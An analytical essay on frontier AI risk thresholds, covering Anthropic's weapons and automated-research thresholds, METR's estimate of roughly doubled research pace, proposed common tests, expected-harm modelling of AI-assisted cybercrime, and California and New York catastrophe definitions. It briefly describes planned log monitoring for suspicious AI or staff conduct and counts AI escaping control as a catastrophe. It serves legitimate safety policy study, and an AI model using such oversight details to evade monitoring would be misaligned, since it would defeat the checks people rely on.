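The thresholds also cover more than the trial did. A person who wants to make a weapon has to choose an agent, obtain materials, produce enough of the agent and release it, and the large effect in the planning trial for Opus 4 was in acquisition. A determined group might also have more time than the volunteers and more skill with the models. The average effect on 77 beginners is weak evidence about the few most capable users, and the trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

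A false alarm also doesn't mean the decision was bad, since acting on an improbable crossing can be right when a miss would be far worse. Even if Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic's later models seem to have become capable enough to need the same safeguards. In September 2026 the company went from saying that it could not rule out CB-1 to judging that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. By Anthropic's own assessments, the safeguards came at most about 15 months early.

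### Whether the companies should state a number

A company that takes precautions without putting a number on the risk can decide first and find the wording afterward. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they defined the risk they would accept, and all twelve got less than 25%. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't see when that tolerance loosens. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's close calls as a function of "vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

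Defenders of the unquantified standard can answer that it still constrains a company because it puts the burden of proof on the company, so a lack of evidence leads to more protection. It also distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, which came out on the same day. This defense works better for the 2025 wording than for the 2026 wording, which lets a company in doubt say it doesn't believe a threshold has been crossed.

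There is a serious case that a stated probability would be worse. Nobody has a count of successful attacks from which to calculate the probability that a model has crossed CB-2. Anterola and colleagues want common numerical limits but found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support one. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A figure of 12% would then mostly reflect the confidence of whoever wrote it down, and staff under commercial pressure could lower it to 9% more easily than they could explain away a failed test. A company that commits to a figure it can't measure may later abandon it, as happened with the sixfold margin.

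But this objection applies much less to the cutoff than to the estimate of the probability. A company can state its cutoff exactly without measuring anything about the model, and it already weighs misses against false alarms each time it decides whether to switch safeguards on. Because Canada's 80% rule for seals was public, Greenpeace could work out what a stricter rule would have required and argue for it.

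A rough estimate would be enough. AI developers could report the probability that a model has crossed a threshold in bands as broad as the 5% to 25% that Canada's fisheries department calls "low". If Anthropic had done this for Opus 4 in 2025 and Mythos 5 in 2026, readers could have checked whether it held both models to the same standard.

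## Anthropic's AI research threshold and action on expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is easier to measure than its weapons thresholds because part of it is a ratio. The ratio compares how fast AI is improving with how fast it would improve without much help from AI, and its reference level is 2. As with the seals, an analyst with the right data can estimate the ratio and put an interval around the estimate. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on progress it expected but had not yet observed.

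### How the policy defines the threshold

Anthropic singles out AI research because faster research could bring on all the other dangerous abilities in quick succession. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

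- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

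The doubling refers to the rate at which models' capabilities improve, not to researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

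Anthropic has changed the baseline since the threshold took this form. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the policy described compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. In late April, the baseline was only the rate expected without AI's help. By July, Anthropic had added the fastest past rate to the baseline and required further acceleration to seem likely rather than just possible. These last two changes make the threshold harder to meet.

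The three conditions also have different standards of proof. "Plausible" could describe a probability of 20%, while "likely" usually means more than 50%. The policy gives neither a probability nor a date for "expect", so it is unclear whether a doubling expected in three years would count.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and systematically check its models' behavior. AI systems would search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to find them, and it must publish its progress in risk reports that an outside expert reviews. None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow its research, and it had launched the security projects by April, before it met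 the threshold.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment and did not try out the unreleased models.

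The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

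Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

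Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The finding may not apply to research that is hard to grade, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably contributed a lot a year earlier. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

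In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the figure is more consistent with a doubling of overall progress than it looks. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing personally. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would require labor to be nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

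Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been removed, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

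### The August risk report

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

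METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a reader of "less than two" would not guess that Anthropic was so close to its threshold that a measurement could barely show the gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

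The words "or expect" make Anthropic's August position harder to defend. A company with a central estimate just under 2 and stronger models on the way needs a reason not to expect 2. Anthropic's reasons were that it thought its estimate was probably too high and was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. But it also believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast, and the attribution to AI only has to be plausible.

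METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### The declaration of November 10

Anthropic disclosed its change of position in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current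 models.

One day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

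Cotra thinks Anthropic could have relied on observation, because METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That reading depends on which past rate is the baseline.

### A common test for three companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a single test that could fit all three companies' wording. Under this test, a model must cause AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

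They reached that figure by counting progress beyond the baseline. A company that moves at double the baseline speed for a year gains 12 extra months of progress. One that moves at five times the baseline speed for three months makes 15 months of progress, which is also 12 extra. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds therefore yield the same gain if "several months" means three. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's version because it takes more advanced AI to trigger, so it is a minimum that every company has already accepted.

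Their test has three steps. First, an auditor measures capability with the ECI. They preferred the ECI to METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) because METR's benchmark was running out of tasks that leading models could not do. New benchmarks can be added to the ECI as old ones become too easy.

The auditor then fits a line through the company's past scores, using either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. Its slope is the baseline rate, r₀. The baseline period has to stay fixed. If the rate of progress rose by 50% every year, it would always be 1.5 times the previous year's rate, but four years after a fixed baseline year it would be more than 5 times the baseline rate.

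In the last step, the auditor compares the newest leading model with an earlier one from the same company. If C is a model's score and t its date, the company has crossed the threshold when

(C_new − C_old)/(t_new − t_old) ≥ 5r₀,

provided that the two models are at least three months apart.

Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was 16.4 points a year, from the rise between Claude 3 Opus (122) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) over 357 days. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below 5. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before it, gives a ratio of 3.29.

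A test based on a fivefold pace can miss the acceleration that Anthropic's threshold describes. A company could double its pace and sustain that for a decade without reaching a ratio of 5. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is right, Anthropic gained nearly 11 months of extra progress in the year to October 2026, almost as much as the 12 months the proposal is based on, but its ratio was less than half of what the test requires. Even 2.9, the top of METR's range, would not have triggered the test.

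### How the baseline changes the verdict

The worked example departs from the method in one respect. Its baseline comes from two models and not from a line fitted through all of them, so the choice of those two models matters a great deal. Here are the results for Mythos Preview with other pairs, calculated from the scores that Anterola and colleagues list:

| Baseline period | Models | Points per year | Mythos pace ÷ baseline |
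|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| March 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

All three ratios are between 2 and 5, but the last, 4.7, is close enough to 5 for a small error to matter. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart. If Opus 4.5 had scored 144 instead of 145, the last ratio would be 5.8, because the later pace would be higher and the baseline lower. The proposal has no significance level, so an auditor would have to treat 4.7 as a pass and 5.8 as a crossing, even though the difference comes from one point in one model's score.

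A baseline can also be too old. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that models' time horizons were growing faster in 2024 and 2025 than over the longer record. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, puts the doubling time at seven months on the original trend and about three and a half months for recent models. On these figures, the steady pace of 2025, before Anthropic's latest acceleration began, would already count as a doubling against a 2018–2024 baseline. Only the condition about automated research would keep it from meeting Anthropic's threshold.

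Anthropic's present wording deals with this by requiring a doubling of the fastest rate sustained over an extended period. METR's main comparison used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch, and METR cautioned that this could exaggerate the later increase. Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to February 2025 was about 1.2 times its average up to Opus 4.5, by the scores above. That period arguably covers three generations, from Claude 3 through Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7. METR's 1.9 falls to roughly 1.5 when measured against that faster pace.

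The policy's other baseline, the rate of progress expected without AI's help, has a similar effect. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and the observed rate would be only 1.6 times this baseline.

The required standard of proof matters too. Suppose METR's interval describes a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio, and the relative error stays the same when the baseline changes. Depending on how the curve is fitted to a lopsided interval, the results are:

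| Baseline | Best estimate | Probability that the ratio is at least 2 | Crossed, with a 20% cutoff | Crossed, with a 50% cutoff | Crossed, with an 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | 37% to 56% | Yes | Unclear | No |
| March 2024 to February 2025 | 1.5 | 5% to 13% | No | No | No |

With METR's baseline, Anthropic counts as having crossed the threshold if the rule requires showing safety with 80% probability, but not if it requires showing danger. A conventional significance test would not settle the matter, because it would reject the hypothesis of no speed-up but, with METR's baseline, could not reject either a ratio below 2 or one above it. With the faster baseline, the probability that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is below even the 20% cutoff.

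These figures are rough, and they leave out the redacted evidence and the alternative analyses, which gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. But they count against Cotra's view that observation alone was enough. They also suggest why Anthropic, reading its own policy strictly, might have relied on expected progress.

### Acting on expected progress

Anthropic argues for acting on forecasts because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark trend changes, the research that caused the change is finished. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own test is backward-looking in the same way, since a model cannot speed up the work that produced it.

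Suppose, for example, that the pace of progress rises steadily from the baseline rate in October 2025 to triple that rate in October 2027. The pace reaches double the baseline in October 2026, but the average pace since October 2025, which a fitted trend measures, does not reach double until October 2027. A company that waited for the average would act a year late, and during that year research would have advanced as much as in two and a half years at the baseline rate.

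Canada's seal managers also rely on projections because surveys detect damage late. But their scientists publish the catches, ice conditions and time horizon used in each projection, so critics can dispute them. Anthropic has not said which future models it is referring to, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

A false alarm from an unverifiable forecast would do little harm, because the precautions Anthropic plans at this threshold are mostly logging, testing and security work that would be useful anyway. A low cutoff therefore makes sense. Because the policy uses "or", a forecast can add a reason to act but can't override one based on observation. Anthropic describes its pace in a document for investors, which may lead some readers to suspect exaggeration, but it also warns investors there that people could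 lose the ability to understand and control parts of its work.

The greater danger is a forecast that leads to no announcement. If Anthropic expected a doubling in August and didn't announce it, nobody without access to its internal forecasts could have known. Outside forecasts were of limited help. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

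Anthropic could make its forecasts checkable without helping its competitors much by giving METR dated predictions of its index scores. METR could publish them beside the actual scores once the models were no longer new. Within a year or so, this would show whether Anthropic's expectations tend to be too high or too low, and so how much weight to give its next statement about the threshold. It would not have helped anyone judge the November declaration when it was made.

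## Proposals to set AI thresholds by expected harm

Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one is open to the public and the other only to vetted users. A capability threshold treats them alike, and so does a threshold for the pace of AI research. Some researchers would therefore set limits on harm instead.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might require that a release raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by no more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. US aviation regulators allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of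 death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Risk thresholds let a company compare different dangers in the same units. If a company sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately, based only on what a model can do, it may tolerate far more expected harm in one area than in the other without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

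The main obstacle is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about the attackers. A company that has to stay below a limit also has a motive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them. A company would choose a risk threshold, model how harm could come about to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that threshold, and use that level as its capability threshold. It would then rely mainly on capability tests. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically block a release.

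Deriving a capability threshold from a risk estimate makes everyday decisions easier to check, but the threshold is only as good as the estimate, which is still uncertain. ICES similarly multiplies a fish stock's limit by a safety factor, but anyone can look up that factor. Outsiders can judge the margin in an AI threshold only if the company also publishes the risk estimate.

### How the size of the harm changes the cutoff

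Suppose one model has a 5% chance of enabling a $100 billion catastrophe, and another has an 80% chance of enabling $500 million in fraud. A rule that requires safeguards when the probability of harm exceeds 20% would cover the fraud but not the catastrophe. But the expected harm is $5 billion from the catastrophe and $400 million from the fraud. If safeguards against either one cost $500 million and would prevent the whole loss, only those against the catastrophe would be worth buying.

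The break-even probability is the cost of the safeguards divided by the loss they prevent. It is 0.5% for the catastrophe and 100% for the fraud. An expected-harm rule therefore sets a different cutoff for each size of harm, which fixes the weakness of a single cutoff that treats every miss as equally bad.

However, the rule requires numerical estimates for events that may never have happened. No test of an AI model could distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster from a one-in-1,000 chance, yet the first adds $1 billion to expected harm and the second adds $10 billion.

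Expected harm also counts a thousand separate deaths the same as a thousand deaths in one accident, but some regulators are stricter about the single accident. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 people to one in 100,000, and of one killing 100 people to one in 10 million. The larger accident kills ten times as many people, but its probability limit is a hundred times lower, so the rule allows a tenth as many expected deaths from it as from the smaller one.

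### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so someone has to translate the scores into harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
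3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change for models with different scores.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The fifth step converts benchmark scores into probabilities. Experts assume that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, a range and a level of confidence, and may revise them after discussion with the others. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives points on a curve that links scores to probabilities. The simulation then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and produces an estimate such as "a 10% probability of more than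 $5 billion in damage a year".

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The researchers also experimented with using language models in place of experts to produce estimates at scale, and one human expert looked for implausible results. The study's main benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

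In a small check of the method, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and covered only estimates for a world without AI, which can be compared with history. The experts' guesses about AI's effect are harder to check.

The method probably underestimates risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such extremes separately. The method also leaves out some connections. For example, more criminals are likely to try an attack if it works more often. The method is slow because one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Anterola and colleagues report that the best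 models scored about 93% on Cybench by July 2026, so a curve based on that benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues used this approach to estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add through cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, or pathway, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

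They subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the company's servers.

Their baseline is $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year. It comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who gave a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten pathways, the last four of which share a row here:

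| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Success rate | Harm per success | Baseline harm | Attempts AI adds | Their success rate | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40 billion | 3 million | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion | 300,000 | 20% | $15 billion |
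| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55 billion | 50,000 | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50 billion | 2,500 | 60% | $6 billion |
| Elite attacks | About 3,300 | 10% to 20% | $50 million to $10 billion | $90 billion | About 160 | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
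| Total | | | | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. Most of the other figures are the team's own illustrative assumptions.

How the company releases the model then makes an enormous difference:

| Release | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | Added harm, $500 billion baseline | Added harm, $1 trillion baseline |
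|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

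Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from state law. Safeguards would bring the total below $1 billion with the middle baseline only if they cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The required level would be 7.4% with the low baseline and 0.74% with the high one.

### Which cyber results hold up

The finding that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm is fairly robust. The calculation leaves out any benefit AI gives defenders, although they use it too. But even if better defenses stopped all the added harm in the first four rows, $18.25 billion would remain, or $3.65 billion with the low baseline.

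The result for vetted users is much weaker, because nobody has measured how well vetting keeps criminals out. If exposure were just over three times what the team assumed, this kind of release would also exceed $1 billion with the middle baseline.

The calculation may also be too low, because it counts only the attempts that AI adds and assumes that criminals who would have attacked anyway gain nothing from the model. If their success rates in the first six rows also rose to the AI-assisted rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. On the other hand, Anterola and colleagues' step-by-step estimate of success against large firms is only 8.4%, compared with 60% from the simulated network. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference.

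The dollar figures also help little in deciding where on the capability scale to set the threshold. With the other assumptions unchanged, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all. Their reason is the jump in ability, since no model had completed the attack before 2026, and they say they would keep the proposal even if the harm estimates changed.

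They would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run couldn't trigger the rule. This doesn't work, because with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 trials and a 92% chance in 50. The rule would need a minimum completion rate above zero and a cutoff for the probability that a model had reached it.

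### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to do the same for biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but concluded that the evidence could not support a figure. Victim surveys and breach records provide data on cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that no useful record exists of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against events.

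The tests are also incomplete. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that the best models had not already mastered, that several organizations had validated, and that covered everything from planning an attack to carrying it out, and found none. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so this pattern could be noise.

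AI has so far helped more with information than with physical work, and Anterola and colleagues argue that the physical stages of an attack limit how much an attacker gains, though they warn that automated laboratories and AI design tools are weakening these barriers. The physical stages do limit the absolute probability of success. But if a model raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, and everything else has a 1% chance of working, the overall chance of success still doubles from 0.5% to 1%, and so does the expected harm.

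They do sketch a future rule that would call for action when the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in success passed a set level, such as a doubling, provided that the increase came from the hardest stages. In other words, the rule would call for action when the probability of exceeding that level was more than 10%. The trial with 153 novices put the probability of a doubling at 13%, which would pass that cutoff, although the trial measured separate tasks and not a whole attack.

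### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
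- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition and adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

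These definitions contain a reference level for harm but no probability cutoff, because neither state puts a number on "foreseeable and material". New York's earlier wording required both greater harm and a higher probability. It set the harm level at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The bill also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

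Neither state forbids a release when expected harm exceeds a limit. Large developers must publish how they define their own capability thresholds and what they do when a model might pose a catastrophic risk. If a company commits a violation, for example by making false statements or breaking its own framework, New York can fine it up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company that sets a lenient threshold and follows it has not broken its framework.

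The laws' $1 billion also differs from the cyber totals because it refers to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Much of the total also seems to fall outside the cyber part of the laws' definition, because it comes from human criminals who use AI as a tool. For biology, by contrast, a threshold designed around a pandemic could miss an attack that kills 60 people, which both states would count as a catastrophe.

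The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is closer in structure to the seal strategy. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, companies define measurable tiers based on capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. Companies must also leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, tests that fail to reveal a model's full ability, and safeguards that don't work as planned. But each company chooses the size of its margin, so two signatories could meet the same requirement with very different cutoffs.

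### Harm compared with what

Any estimate of added harm depends on the baseline. When AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit "marginal risk", the increase in risk that a model causes. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Murray and colleagues note that no comparable baseline exists for a new danger, such as a model escaping human control.

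Even a baseline "without AI" is hard to find. Some criminals already use AI, so the $500 billion estimate probably includes part of the harm that Anterola and colleagues want to measure separately.

The bigger dispute is whether to compare a model with a world without AI or with the models that others have released. OpenAI takes other developers' behavior into account through its own concept of marginal risk, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standard if competitors don't. A good argument for this is that if anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. In the formula for the best cutoff, a miss then does less harm, so action requires stronger evidence.

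The argument depends on the other model being a substitute, available to the same people for the same purposes. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. A competitor's temporary lapse is therefore a poor reason to release a model for download.

Total harm can also grow without limit if companies measure only what their models add to the harm possible with competitors' models. Suppose ten companies, one after another, release models that each add $900 million a year to the harm possible with existing models. Each company stays below a $1 billion limit, but together they add $9 billion. The problem is worse if companies also count models that they only expect others to release. Two companies preparing equally dangerous models could each assume that the other will release its model, and both could report no added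 harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could justify recklessness this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

California and New York reject the competitor baseline for risks from information. Both exclude these risks only if the information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer.

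A developer could publish its model's harm measured against both baselines. The comparison with a world without AI shows how far the industry as a whole has moved toward a limit, so the developer could use it to judge whether the limit has been passed. The comparison with available models shows how much harm the company's own safeguards can still prevent, which would help it choose a response. If it published only this second comparison, its model could seem safer simply because competitors had released more dangerous ones, much as northern cod looked healthier when rising natural deaths lowered the stock's limit.

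## Expert forecasts of when AI will cross a threshold

Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for researchers to calculate the probabilities used in an expected-harm rule from past cases. Researchers can instead ask biologists and practiced forecasters to estimate these probabilities, and a company or government could act once the estimates passed a cutoff. This works only if forecasters anticipate that AI will cross a threshold, or at least notice soon after it does.

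### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

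The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, and for some of these with safeguards added. The median expert's answers included:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
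| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

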